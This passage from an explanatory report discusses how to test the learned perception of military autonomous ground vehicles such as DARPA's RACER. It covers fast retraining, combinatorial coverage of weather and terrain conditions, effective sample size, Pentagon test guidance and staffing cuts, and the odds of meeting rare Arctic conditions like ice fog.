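JPL's newer approach, described in *RoadRunner* (2024), replaces most of these steps with a single network. The network converts camera and lidar data into one overhead view, so that a bush's color and lidar points end up in the same part of the map. It then predicts height and risk for the whole map, including places with few lidar points. For example, it may be able to predict a ditch from just a dark line across the grass in the image.

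The training labels come from the vehicle's own drives, through the delayed labeling described earlier. After a drive, the existing software builds a fuller map, using measurements taken when the vehicle was closer to each patch of ground. Engineers then train the network to predict that map from the earlier data alone.

Nobody has to outline bushes by hand, so an hour of driving can yield thousands of training examples. As with the LAGR robots, the network also learns mistakes in the labels, such as soft mud that the old rules mark as safe because it is flat. The vehicle mostly gets close to ground that a driver or planner has already chosen, so the labels are probably best where the driving is easiest.

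The software must also estimate its own uncertainty so that the vehicle can slow down before a blind crest. X-Racer's confidence map depends on how densely lidar points cover a place and how close the vehicle has come to it. The map therefore indicates how well the sensors have measured a surface, but not whether the software interprets it correctly. Snow filling a ditch could return plenty of lidar points and be rated with high confidence, although the vehicle would sink into it. A better confidence estimate would also fall when the scene differs from the training data, and testers could check it by counting errors separately at each level of confidence.

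### Soldiers use the vehicles

In October 2025, the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade used the tracked vehicle in a demonstration at Fort Hood. The vehicle carried a mine-clearing charge, an explosive line that a rocket throws across a minefield to blast open a lane. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) presents this as a way to protect engineers, who would otherwise have to approach the minefield. A remote-controlled vehicle would also provide much of this protection, as long as its radio link worked. The article gives no details of how far the vehicle drove on its own or how it detected obstacles, so the demonstration provides little evidence about perception.

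A month later, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment took the Polaris vehicles into an exercise at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin. The regiment plays the enemy there and sent the vehicles on long-range reconnaissance with surveillance equipment. Young said robots could replace scouts who now go 12 or 15 kilometers into enemy territory. Sergeant First Class Gavin Ros said the system was working very well for what his unit needed.

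The Fort Irwin exercise is better evidence than the breaching demonstration because soldiers used the vehicles for their own task against an opposing force. It was a good test of usefulness, but it showed little about whether the software could handle a new place, because DARPA had held experiments at Fort Irwin since 2022 and it was the program's most familiar site.

### From weeks to a day

In the same article, Young says that retraining a model for a new environment would normally take weeks and can now be done in a day. DARPA doesn't define when the day starts or ends. It could mean a day of computing after engineers have collected and checked the data, or a day from the vehicle's arrival to its first useful drive. The article also leaves out the amount of data, the share of labels that people made or corrected, and the model's accuracy before and after.

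*DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*, an article in the trade magazine Inside GNSS, reports that the final experiment validated the rapid retraining. DARPA's own article says only that the experiment proved the perception architecture. The Inside GNSS article adds no measurements, so it does not independently support the claim about retraining.

Retraining within a day is still plausible if most of the labels are generated automatically and training starts from an existing model. In 2022, the XVIII Airborne Corps had its satellite-image algorithms retrained overnight. For a RACER vehicle, much of the work would be handling data. Five hours of driving at four terabytes an hour produce 20 terabytes, which take almost four and a half hours to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. A team could save time by physically moving the disks or keeping only the most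 useful recordings.

The schedule would be much tighter if people had to label all the images, because one camera recording ten frames a second produces 180,000 frames in those five hours. People could label a small selection, such as scenes where the vehicle stopped for no good reason, and leave the rest to the software. Hand labels would also help with new kinds of object. Young told AFCEA that the software had no category for barbed-wire fences, which he had just encountered at one site, and automatic labels from the same software would not have supplied one.

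The vehicle also has to reach the new terrain before anyone can record data there. That is easy at a training area in Texas, but an army may want its first robots to enter ground its people can't reach safely. Data from the army's own side of the front would help if the terrain were similar. Data recorded on a single dry day also contains no examples of the same fields after a week of rain.

### Large pre-trained vision models

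Large pre-trained vision models can also reduce the need for local data. Developers train such a model on a huge, varied collection of images before adapting it to a particular task. Because the model already responds to textures, shapes and common objects, a small classifier added to it may need far fewer labeled examples of Texas scrub than a model trained from scratch. Some of these models also connect images with words, so an engineer could prompt one to find "barbed wire" without first collecting pictures of fences.

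This should help most with hazards that are visible and common in photographs, and less with soil strength, which often doesn't show in an image. A model trained on ordinary photographs may also transfer poorly to thermal images. A wire less than a pixel wide in the image will be hard for any model to find.

DARPA's accounts of RACER include no figures for how much pre-training reduces the need for local data. A developer could measure this by training two models, one with pre-training and one without, on data from all sites but one. Each model would then be tested on new courses at the remaining site after training on zero, one, or five hours of local data. If the pre-trained model did as well after one hour as the other did after five, pre-training would have saved four hours of local driving. The developer would have to repeat the experiment at a snowy site before claiming the same saving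 for snow.

### Testing a model that is one day old

Young told AFCEA that RACER would never have enough data because off-road conditions vary too much, and that its software therefore had to be designed to adapt to unfamiliar situations. The program collected less data than planned. Young considered variety more important than volume, and DARPA gave the teams less data in the second phase to see how well their software would generalize.

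Fast retraining is useful because a vehicle sent to Finland could learn about Finnish trees from a day's driving there. An army that can retrain quickly can also spend less effort predicting where it will fight.

But retraining changes the model's parameters, so earlier test results no longer fully apply. A version that handles Texas creeks better may miss ditches at Fort Irwin that the earlier version detected. The Army's safety confirmation for a vehicle also lasts only while its configuration stays the same. Updating the model in a day is therefore much less useful if retesting it takes two months.

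Suppose a team spends five hours driving, five copying data and making labels, and ten training. Four hours of the day remain for testing. At 10 miles an hour, one vehicle covers 40 miles in that time. Even if it needs no interventions at all, the rule used earlier for crash rates gives, with 95 percent confidence, only

$$\text{intervention rate} < \frac{3}{40} \text{ per mile}$$

or fewer than one every 13 miles. A vehicle that needs help that often would complete a 15-kilometer reconnaissance trip unaided only about half the time. With 12 vehicles, the number DARPA used in the third experiment, the team could cover 480 miles and show fewer than one intervention every 160 miles. The chance of completing the trip would then be at least 94 percent, provided that the test ground was as difficult as the ground on the mission.

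A test office could speed up the retest by running the new version overnight on sealed recordings from earlier sites and comparing its results with the old version's. Suppose the recordings contain 400 hazards, of which the old version detects 380. The new version detects 10 of the hazards that the old one missed but misses 30 that the old one detected. Recall falls from 95 to 90 percent, and the number of missed hazards doubles from 20 to 40. If most of the new misses are ditches, the team can work on ditch detection or keep the old version for places with many ditches.

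Recordings are less useful for testing driving. If the new software chooses to turn left where the vehicle originally turned right, there is no footage of the route to the left. So the team still needs some new drives, preferably on ground it didn't use for retraining.

Fast retraining reduces the need for training data from every possible battlefield, but it makes a varied, sealed test collection more valuable. The Army would have to build that collection beforehand, through field campaigns in many kinds of terrain and weather. RACER's recordings from California and Texas could be part of it, but testers could not use them to check whether an update had made the vehicle perform worse in snow.

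A commander who needs the vehicle immediately could also limit its speed until more test results are available. With the brakes and response time assumed above, slowing from 25 to 12.5 miles an hour cuts the stopping distance from 21 meters to about 7. The vehicle could then stop in time for many hazards that the new model detects late, but not for those it misses completely.

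## Measuring what a field campaign has covered

To build a varied, sealed test collection, a test office needs a list of the conditions that matter and a way to count how many its recordings contain. The Army's climatic design types already provide a worldwide list, but the Army wrote them for hardware, and they rely on an assumption that is often wrong for learned perception.

### The logic of extremes

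The assumption is that equipment that works at both ends of a temperature range will also work in the middle. For a rubber seal around a hatch, this is usually safe. Cold stiffens the rubber until it no longer fills the gap, and heat softens it until it squeezes out of place, so leakage is lowest somewhere in the middle and rises toward both ends. If $L(T)$ is the leakage at temperature $T$, then for every temperature between the cold limit $T_c$ and the hot limit $T_h$,

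$$L(T) \le \max\{L(T_c),\, L(T_h)\}$$

Two tests therefore cover the whole range. Engineers usually know the exceptions. For example, an aircraft's performance changes abruptly near the speed of sound, so they plan extra tests there. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that learned models have no comparable theory to predict where abrupt changes will occur. Unacceptable results can be scattered throughout the range instead of at its edges.

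Suppose a developer trains a detector on images of trucks in the desert and in snow. In nearly all the images, the truck is darker than the ground, so the model can score well by detecting dark shapes on a bright surface. It passes its tests in July at Yuma and in January at Fort Greely. In October it is used in a wet farm field, where the soil is as dark as the truck, mud covers the hull and puddles reflect the sky. The detector misses the truck and reports the shadow of a hay bale between two puddles. Although the field's temperature is between those of the two test sites, its dark, wet ground looks unlike either. A larger model trained on more varied images is less likely to depend on such a crude rule.

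Some visual conditions can be ranked by difficulty, as temperature can. Thicker fog hides more of a vehicle, so a detector that works when visibility is 500 meters will probably work when it is a kilometer. Greater distance also makes detection harder, although a vehicle close enough to fill the frame may confuse the detector too. For these factors, testers can concentrate on the most difficult conditions and check a few easier ones. Terrain and vegetation can't be ranked this way, so testers have to sample both pine forests and cornfields, for example.

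### Extending the climate categories

Planners still have good reasons to start with the climate categories. The categories cover the whole world, so a planner who works through them won't forget a region. Army commands and contractors already use them, and the Army has test sites, roads and staff for the main ones. A new list could take many years to approve, given that the 2020 regulation appeared more than eleven years after its draft. Temperature and sunlight also help predict what a thermal camera will record.

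Developers of perception systems would need to add at least six factors. The levels below are only one possible choice.

| Factor | Possible levels | How a crew could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, twilight, night | Light meter |
| Sun angle | High, medium, low | Calculation from the time and place |
| Ground cover | Bare soil, grass, crops, patchy snow, full snow | Photographs of marked plots, morning and evening |
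| Foliage | None, bare branches, full leaf | Photographs from a fixed post |
| Obscurants (anything in the air that hides the target) | None, dust, fog, rain or snow, smoke | Visibility meter and an observer near the target |
| Background | Open ground, tree line, rocks, buildings | A label for each target position |

These levels make 2,700 combinations, or 21,600 with the eight older climate categories. Some are impossible, such as a high sun at night, but far too many remain for any field campaign to cover.

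The number also depends on where the planner divides each factor. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that coverage methods require continuous quantities to be reduced to a finite set of values. If "fog" means any visibility below one kilometer, a recording made in 900-meter visibility fills the same cell in the table as one made in 50-meter visibility, although the second is much harder for a camera.

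### Design domains for self-driving cars

The car industry has a standard way to write such a list. ISO (2023), the international standards body, published ISO 34503, which sets out how to describe an operational design domain for an automated road vehicle. It arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy, so a company can start with "weather" and work down to particular kinds and amounts of rain. Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) gives the three top categories:

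- scenery, meaning things that don't move, such as roads, bridges and traffic lights;
- environmental conditions, such as weather;
- dynamic elements, meaning all movable objects and actors.

According to its table of contents, the ISO standard also covers the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions a vehicle will actually encounter. Comparing this with the vehicle's design domain can reveal a problem before any test. If a robot truck's design domain excludes visibility below 200 meters, and fog in the valley where it will work reduces visibility below that on many autumn mornings, the army needs a different truck or another plan for those mornings.

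Armies could use this format, but they would have to add ditches, soft ground, vegetation and people trying to hide. A design domain is only a statement of what the developer intends. Testers still need data from each part of it to find out whether the system works there.

A vehicle could also use the list while driving. The guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from the learned model to a simpler, more dependable one when it detects signs that the learned model is unreliable. A monitor can check visibility or darkness fairly easily, but detecting that the bushes around the vehicle are of a kind missing from the training data would be harder.

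### Counting cells and pairs

To calculate combinatorial coverage, the tester first chooses how many factors to combine at a time, a number called $t$. If $D^t$ is the set of combinations in the data and $U^t$ is the set of all possible ones, the coverage is

$$CC^t = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where the vertical bars mean "the number of."

Consider an invented campaign with four factors:

- terrain: desert, northern forest, tropical forest or farmland;
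- season: spring, summer, autumn or winter;
- light: day, twilight or night;
- visibility: clear, dust, fog, or falling rain or snow (counted as one state).

The four factors make 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 192 cells, each combining one value from every factor. The crew visits the desert in summer, the northern forest in winter and the tropical forest in spring. At each site it records by day and by night, both in clear air and with one obscurant (dust in the desert, snow in the north and rain in the tropics). That fills 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells, or about 6 percent of the total.

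Pairs give a kinder result.

| Factors | Possible pairs | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and season | 16 | 3 |
| Terrain and light | 12 | 6 |
| Terrain and visibility | 16 | 6 |
| Season and light | 12 | 6 |
| Season and visibility | 16 | 6 |
| Light and visibility | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 84 | 33 (39%) |

The campaign also covers 11 of the 15 single levels, or 73 percent, and 36 of the 208 possible triples, or 17 percent. Both 73 percent and 6 percent are accurate coverage figures for this campaign, so a coverage figure means little without its value of $t$.

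Some of the gaps take little extra work to fill. If the crew also recorded at twilight on each visit, it would cover nine more pairs without extra travel, bringing the total to 42, or 50 percent. Alternatively, a single recording of farmland in autumn, at twilight and in fog, would add six new pairs, because the campaign missed all four of those levels.

The campaign could have covered all 84 pairs with 16 ideally chosen cells, only four more than it filled. But those cells include every terrain in every season, so the crew would need 16 visits instead of three, each with the right visibility at the right time of day. The number of cells is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a campaign.

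Testers should remove impossible cells from the total. If they rule out dust in the tropical forest all year and in the northern forest in winter, 177 cells and 83 pairs remain. The campaign then covers 7 percent of cells and 40 percent of pairs, almost the same as before. Testers should rule out cells cautiously, since a planner might well have ruled out snow on Bourbon Street before the storm that Waymo later simulated.

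A commander is less interested in the whole table than in the part the unit will encounter. Set-difference coverage addresses this by calculating the share of combinations in one data set, $T$, that are missing from another, $S$:

$$SDCC^t = \frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

An autumn mission on farmland, at all hours and in clear air, rain and fog, contains 22 pairs, and the campaign missed 18 of them, or 82 percent. A winter mission in the northern forest, with snow in place of rain, also contains 22 pairs, and the campaign missed nine, or 41 percent. The same campaign, with the same overall coverage, can therefore miss twice as many of the pairs in one mission as in another.

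### Missing combinations and lost accuracy

Engineers borrowed this method from software testing. In ordinary software, interactions among a small number of components cause nearly all failures, so tests of pairs and triples can find most faults. It is much less certain that learned models fail this way. The guidebook warns that covering arrays, sets of tests that include every pair or triple, may not reveal the full range of a model's behavior. The 16 ideal cells above would leave 176 untested, and a detector might fail only when a low sun, wet ground and a tree line occur together.

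Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used pictures of handwritten digits to measure how coverage relates to accuracy. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether that digit normally has a closed loop, the amount of ink, and which of 25 regions the image fell into when another network compressed it to a few numbers. The four factors give each image six pairs of values, and they counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its pairs was missing from the upright images.

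| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Test pairs missing from the upright images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

The classifier did worse on uncovered images at every angle. This supports using coverage to find difficult test cases. A test office with time to label only a few hundred images could start with the uncovered ones.

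However, the classifier's accuracy on covered images still fell from 96 percent to 21 percent as the rotation angle increased, because rotation was not one of the four factors. The share of missing test pairs also did not track overall accuracy. It was 7 percent at both 15 and 75 degrees, though accuracy was 95 percent at 15 degrees and 20 percent at 75. Cody and colleagues emphasize the reverse measure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images, which rose steadily as accuracy fell. But that measure does not show what the mission contains that the training data lack, which is what a tester usually wants to know.

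When Cody and colleagues left out the 25 regions, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because loops and ink hardly change when a digit is rotated. An army could make the same mistake by recording temperature and humidity in detail but leaving out ground cover.

Earlier critics had claimed that coverage has no correlation with errors on natural inputs, and Cody and colleagues say their results clearly refute this. The results are a fairly weak counterexample for military use, because rotated digits are much simpler than vehicles in a landscape. The correct answer was also one of the factors, so an uncovered "7" may be one that landed in a region where the training set had no 7s, which is close to saying it looked like a different digit. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites another study by Lanus and colleagues in which a data set with greater coverage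 led to a better model.

The experiment would be fairly easy to repeat on field recordings with good weather logs. A developer would train one detector without any images of a particular combination of conditions, such as foggy mornings in a forest, while keeping other forest images and other foggy ones. The developer would then train a second detector on the same number of images, with that combination included, and compare the two detectors' errors on it. Repeating this for 20 or 30 combinations would show which gaps reduce accuracy, so crews could spend their time on those.

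### What 100,000 frames are worth

A single frame is enough to mark a cell as covered, so coverage reveals nothing about how precisely a team has measured performance there. The number of frames is a poor guide too, because, as with the vehicle videos described earlier, the effective sample size is much smaller. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for it. If $n$ frames come in groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

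$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between results in the same group. If $r$ is 0, frames from one day are no more alike than frames from different days. If it is 1, the detector gets every frame from a given day right or every one wrong, and each day counts as a single frame.

A campaign that records 100,000 frames over ten days has 10,000 in each group. With $r = 0.1$, they carry as much information as

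$$\frac{100{,}000}{1 + 9{,}999 \times 0.1} \approx 100$$

independent frames.

For a detector with an average recall of 90 percent, a correlation of 0.1 means that recall varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, which is quite plausible outdoors. A team that treated all 100,000 frames as independent would report its recall to within 0.2 points, when the actual margin is about 6 points.

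| Recording plan | Total frames | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days, 100 frames a day | 1,000 | 92 |
| 10 days, 10,000 frames a day | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 days, 1,000 frames a day | 100,000 | 991 |

Recording a hundred times as many frames each day adds almost no information, while spreading the same 100,000 frames over 100 days makes them equivalent to ten times as many independent frames. A crew should therefore prefer recording for an hour on each of ten days to recording for ten hours on one day. If fog occurs on only one day, the foggy frames provide about as much information as ten independent frames, however long the camera runs.

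The formula is a simplification because a single value of $r$ can't describe a whole day exactly. Frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, while frames from morning and evening may differ a lot. Days in the same week can also resemble one another, which would make the real sample even smaller. And ten days are too few to estimate $r$ well. A team can deal with most of these problems by reporting the number of separate days behind each score and calculating that score's margin of error from the variation between days.

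### What Pentagon guidance asks for

The Department of Defense manual for operational testers took effect in December 2024. It focuses on supervised learning (training on labeled examples) and does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. Test plans must describe how the training and test data differ, including how well the data cover the expected operating conditions. Testers must also define the full range of operating conditions and justify their conclusions about the system's performance across that range. The test strategy must include simulation for rare and dangerous conditions.

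The manual leaves testers to set their own criteria for an adequate test, but gives two examples. The first is how similar the test data are to the training data. The second is which interactions between features are present in or absent from a data set, compared with the operational environment. This second criterion is essentially set-difference coverage, with the mission as $T$ and the test data as $S$.

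The manual does not require a particular list of factors, a minimum coverage or a minimum number of days per condition. Some flexibility is sensible because the manual must apply to ship radars as well as truck cameras, but this flexibility also lets a program raise its coverage by leaving out a factor that is hard to cover. If the campaign in the earlier example dropped season from its table, it would cover 18 of the remaining 40 pairs, raising its coverage from 39 to 45 percent without any new recordings.

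The guidebook for developmental testers calls for measuring average and worst-case performance separately, in addition to coverage and representativeness. A planned grid of conditions may be enough to measure the average, but to find the worst cases, testers should choose each test based on the result of the last. If a detector misses a truck on wet soil at dusk, for example, the crew could find out which condition matters by moving the truck to dry soil, then waiting for daylight. This requires a more flexible schedule than most campaigns have.

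The guidebook also recommends data cards, which are short documents listing where a data set came from, when and why it was collected, and its known limits. A coverage table would fit naturally on such a card. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the Department of Defense had not yet issued official guidance on how to meet its requirements for validating training and test data. Later that year, the Department of Defense (2025) produced a companion guidebook for autonomous systems.

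### Fewer people to check

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual and oversees operational tests of major weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year by removing redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

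*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 89 authorized civilian positions at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives a higher original count of 94 employees, and a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives 126 civilian positions. The group for land warfare, which presumably reviews most ground robots, fell from 19 positions to four, then rose to five by January. The number of programs the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although GAO attributes that drop to several factors.

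The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops. A stopped contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. These are the views of people whose office had just lost most of its staff, but the loss of positions and data access is not in dispute. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might not affect safety.

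GAO did not examine AI programs separately. Yuma and Fort Greely can still run field campaigns despite the cuts, because the armed services conduct their own tests. The cuts have more effect on judging whether a campaign was broad enough. The manual sets no minimum coverage, so someone has to read the test plan and object if, for example, three sites in three seasons aren't enough. A program manager with a deadline has little reason to object, and the independent office now has fewer people who can.

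Some programs may avoid that review. According to the lawmakers' letter, only 15 of roughly 110 programs using a faster route for prototypes and early fielding were on the oversight list in February 2026. The lawmakers also wrote that by July 31, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what testers found.

A standard coverage table would be especially useful to a small staff, because even a reviewer who knows little about detectors could see within a minute that, for example, the row for autumn is empty.

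## Conditions that cannot be scheduled

The remedy for an empty row in a coverage table depends on why the recording is missing. Nobody may have paid for another trip, or a crew may have gone to the right place in the right month, but the fog never formed or the snow melted two days early.

| Why the condition is missing | Examples | The difficulty for testers |
|---|---|---|
| It is rare | Dust storms, whiteout, ice fog | It may not occur during the visit, or even that year |
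| It is brief | First snow, thaw, leaf fall | It comes every year, but the date moves and it may last only a few days |
| It is dangerous or restricted | Wildfire smoke, floods | Crews can't safely enter it, and nobody may start one for a test |
| The accessible sites don't have it | Large dune fields, sandy river plains, air at −70 °F | Waiting longer doesn't help |
| Only war produces it | Burning vehicles, ruined ground | Staging it would mean destroying a great deal of equipment and land |

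Even at a cold-weather test center, ice fog and heavy snowfall can be rare. Sands, Ohman and Sanger (1971) report in *Environmental Guide for Arctic Testing Activities at Fort Greely, Alaska* that ice fog restricted visibility there in about 2.6 percent of January hours between 1945 and 1962. In midwinter, snow or other precipitation reduced visibility to below one mile less than 0.5 percent of the time. Fort Greely is therefore a good place to photograph vehicles on snow, but not through heavy snowfall.

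Brief conditions, such as thaws, are more dependable. NOAA's *Ft. Greely/Allen AAF AK*, a climate summary for 1973 to 1996, lists an average of 54 freeze-thaw cycles a year. A crew that stays long enough will get a thaw, but it may last only an afternoon. Some thaws arrive in midwinter with the chinook, a warm wind that comes down through a mountain pass. The edge of the warm air can be so sharp that a driver can cross back and forth between warm and cold.

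Testers cannot schedule wildfire smoke because they would not start a large wildfire to test a camera. High Country News reports that rockets exploding at Yuma in 2005 likely started an accidental fire that burned 26,000 acres of a neighboring wildlife refuge. A crew could drive toward a wildfire that is already burning, but firefighters need the roads and the airspace.

Flames may be so bright in a thermal image that a camera with automatic contrast loses the cooler vehicles nearby. A range crew can start testing for this by burning one scrapped truck. It is much harder to reproduce a battlefield road lined with wrecks, some still warm, where the detector has to pick out the one tank that still works.

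### The spring that came early

In 2025 the Army needed cold air to test a seven-layer set of winter clothing meant for temperatures from 45 °F down to −65 °F, but spring came early to the Alaskan center. "It wasn't getting cold enough outside," test officer Cullen Wilkes told Schauer, so the team moved the test to a cold chamber in Arizona.

Nine soldiers from an Alaskan airborne division spent five days there, working in the chamber in two-hour sessions with half-hour breaks. Some moved sandbags while others marched, and electric fans supplied wind while they rested. Staff used heart-rate and temperature monitors to decide when to take someone out. Soldiers had apparently tried the same clothing outdoors at Fort Greely that winter (Schauer, 2025, *Arctic Mobility Sustainment System tested at US Army Arctic Regions Test Center*), so the chamber probably supplemented a field test.

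The substitution was a good one because heat loss depends mainly on temperature, wind, damp and exertion, and the staff could control most of these. The chamber could also reach −65 °F, a temperature that does not appear in NOAA's summary for Fort Greely. Testers would have learned almost nothing about a detector from the same five days, because the background would have been a chamber wall.

A delay of a few weeks can greatly change the conditions for an outdoor test. In NOAA's average year, Fort Greely has about 86 hours at −26 °F or colder in January, 69 in February and 9 in March. A program whose equipment arrives in March instead of January can lose about nine-tenths of its test hours at those temperatures.

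### Is the cold season shrinking?

One early spring is weak evidence of a trend, and the local temperature record is not clear-cut. Alaska Climate Research Center's *Climate Change in Alaska* reports that Delta Junction warmed by 9.4 °F in winter and 4.0 °F in spring between 1949 and 2020. The record also applies to the test center, because the two places share a station in the National Weather Service's *Weather observations for the past three days*. But from 1976 to 2020 the warming was only 2.1 °F in winter and 1.1 °F in spring. Much of the change seems to have come in one step in 1976, when a long-lived pattern in the Pacific changed phase and began sending more warm southerly air into Alaska.

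Testers care more about cold spells than about averages, and the evidence of decline is stronger for cold spells. Alaska Public Media's *Fairbanks famously severe cold snaps are getting less cold and more rare* (2019) reports climate specialist Rick Thoman's finding that cold snaps in Fairbanks had become milder and less frequent over about 80 years. He found a similar trend in parts of Interior Alaska where the population had not grown, so city traffic can't be the main cause. *Coldest Days Trends*, an analysis of 609 American weather stations from 1950 to 2021, also finds fewer very cold days and shorter runs of them.

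In the winter of 2025–26, Fairbanks had a 33-day deep freeze, its longest since 1966, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Alaska climate report*. The Juneau Empire reported that the city had recorded 29 days at −40 °F or colder by mid-March. The Arctic as a whole was warm that winter, as the International Arctic Research Center's *Accelerated rates of warming in the Arctic continue* (2026) notes, so the long-term warming trend had not reversed.

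These winter-to-winter swings are probably a bigger problem for a test planner than the long-term trend. Between 1954 and 1968, the number of days on which Fort Greely reached −25 °F, the center's threshold for a suitable test day, ranged from 13 in one winter to 44 in another. The airfield's records would allow the same count for recent winters, which would be more informative than any regional average.

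Ice fog has declined more clearly. The Alaska Climate Research Center estimates that it has become 60 to 70 percent less frequent at two airfields in the Fairbanks area since 1948. Nobody kept a continuous record of the fog, so the researchers counted times when the air was cold enough and visibility was poor. According to the Geophysical Institute, Fairbanks had a median of 16.5 ice-fog days a winter from 1950 to 1980, and about 6 a year from 1990 to 2020. *Climatology and trends of fog in the Svalbard region* (Singh and Sporre, 2026) reports that fog has also become less common at most sites around Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. A planner who relies on an old handbook may therefore overestimate the chance of fog.

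### The odds of meeting fog in two weeks

The 2008 draft of the Army's environmental regulation gives tundra an average of 32 days a year with fog, ice fog or whiteout. If each day is independent of the others and equally likely to be foggy, the chance that a 14-day trial misses a condition found on $d$ days a year is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \left(1 - \frac{d}{365}\right)^{14}$$

| Days a year with the condition | Chance that 14 days miss it | Days needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
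|---|---|---|
| 32 (the draft's figure for tundra) | 28% | 33 |
| 16.5 (Fairbanks ice fog, 1950 to 1980) | 52% | 65 |
| 6 (Fairbanks ice fog, 1990 to 2020) | 79% | 181 |
| 2 | 93% | 546 |

The time needed in the last row is a year and a half because, on these assumptions, about one year in seven would have no such day.

Neither assumption is true of real weather. Conditions are seasonal, which helps a planner who knows when they occur. Suppose all 32 days fall between November 13 and March 18, the 126 days that Sands and colleagues define as the cold-test season. The chance that a 14-day winter trial includes none of them drops from 28 percent to about 2 percent, while a July trial is certain to include none. The draft's total also mixes conditions with different seasons, since ordinary fog on Arctic coasts occurs mostly in summer. A planner would have to separate these conditions before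 choosing a month.

Clustering works against the planner. Sands and colleagues stress that cold at Fort Greely comes in spells of several days, and ice fog follows the cold. Cole, in *Carl Benson and the secrets of ice fog*, mentions six ice-fog periods in the Fairbanks area in the winter of 1961–62. Suppose the 32 days come as eight spells of four days each, starting at random. A 14-day trial meets part of a spell if the spell begins on any of the 14 days or the three before them, which makes 17 possible starting days. The chance that it misses all eight in a 126-day winter is roughly

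$$\left(1 - \frac{17}{126}\right)^{8} = 31\%$$

| How the 32 days fall | Chance that a 14-day trial misses them all |
|---|---|
| Singly, at any time of year | 28% |
| In eight spells, at any time of year | 68% |
| Singly, all in winter, with a winter trial | 2% |
| In eight spells, all in winter, with a winter trial | 31% |

Choosing the right season and allowing for spells gives about the same answer as the simplest calculation, but this is a coincidence. The odds would be worse if the spells were longer and fewer.

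Splitting its time into two separate seven-day visits would lower a crew's chance of missing every spell from 31 to 25 percent, but would require a second journey.

### What a clean record proves

Meeting the condition is only the start, because the team then needs enough trials in it. If a system's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

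$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, which gave the earlier limits on crash and intervention rates for self-driving vehicles.

If a detector finds all 12 vehicles that pass in fog, its miss rate could still be as high as 25 percent by the rule of three (3/$n$, at 95 percent confidence). The exact limit is 22 percent, because the approximation is slightly high for small $n$. The detector would need 60 passes without a miss to show a miss rate below 5 percent.

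The trials also have to be independent. If all 12 passes took place on one morning, they count in the worst case as a single trial, and one success rules out only miss rates above 95 percent. Sixty independent foggy mornings at Fairbanks would take ten years at the recent rate of six ice-fog days a year. A team that can vary the vehicles, distances and light within each morning may get several independent trials from it, but should check this by comparing results from different foggy days.

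### Staying longer, or leaving a camera behind

In the eight-spell example, a 30-day stay would reduce the chance of missing every spell from 31 percent to 9 percent, and a 60-day stay to less than 1 percent. The Army keeps some equipment in Alaska for that long. StrategyPage (2021) reproduces an account of an M1A2 tank that drove more than 2,000 miles there over three seasons, after extensive tests at Yuma. Temperatures below zero caused faults that had not appeared in the desert. A single winter might have been enough to find them, so the case shows the value of a second site more clearly than the value of a long stay.

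A camera on a mast costs much less to keep in the field than people and tanks. It could record one minute of every hour and switch to continuous recording whenever a visibility meter dropped below a kilometer. The hourly minutes alone would add up to 146 hours of footage over a year, including the first snow and every thaw. The infrared sensor described earlier, which recorded three metal objects in a field for more than a year, shows that such long-term recording is practical in at least one climate.

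The Alaskan center already leaves items outdoors for long periods. *Above the Arctic Circle* (Zachgo, 2011) mentions nine long-term storage tests that staff checked every summer. A camera needs much more attention than a crate because it must have power and a clear window at −40°. If frost covers the window whenever there is ice fog, the camera will miss the conditions it was left there to record.

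Recordings from a fixed camera, like those from a repeated driving route, are better for measuring the effect of weather than for testing how well a detector works in a new place. The crew should leave real vehicles in view and move them every few weeks, or a detector could learn that a bright patch in a particular spot is always a truck.

### Going where the weather is

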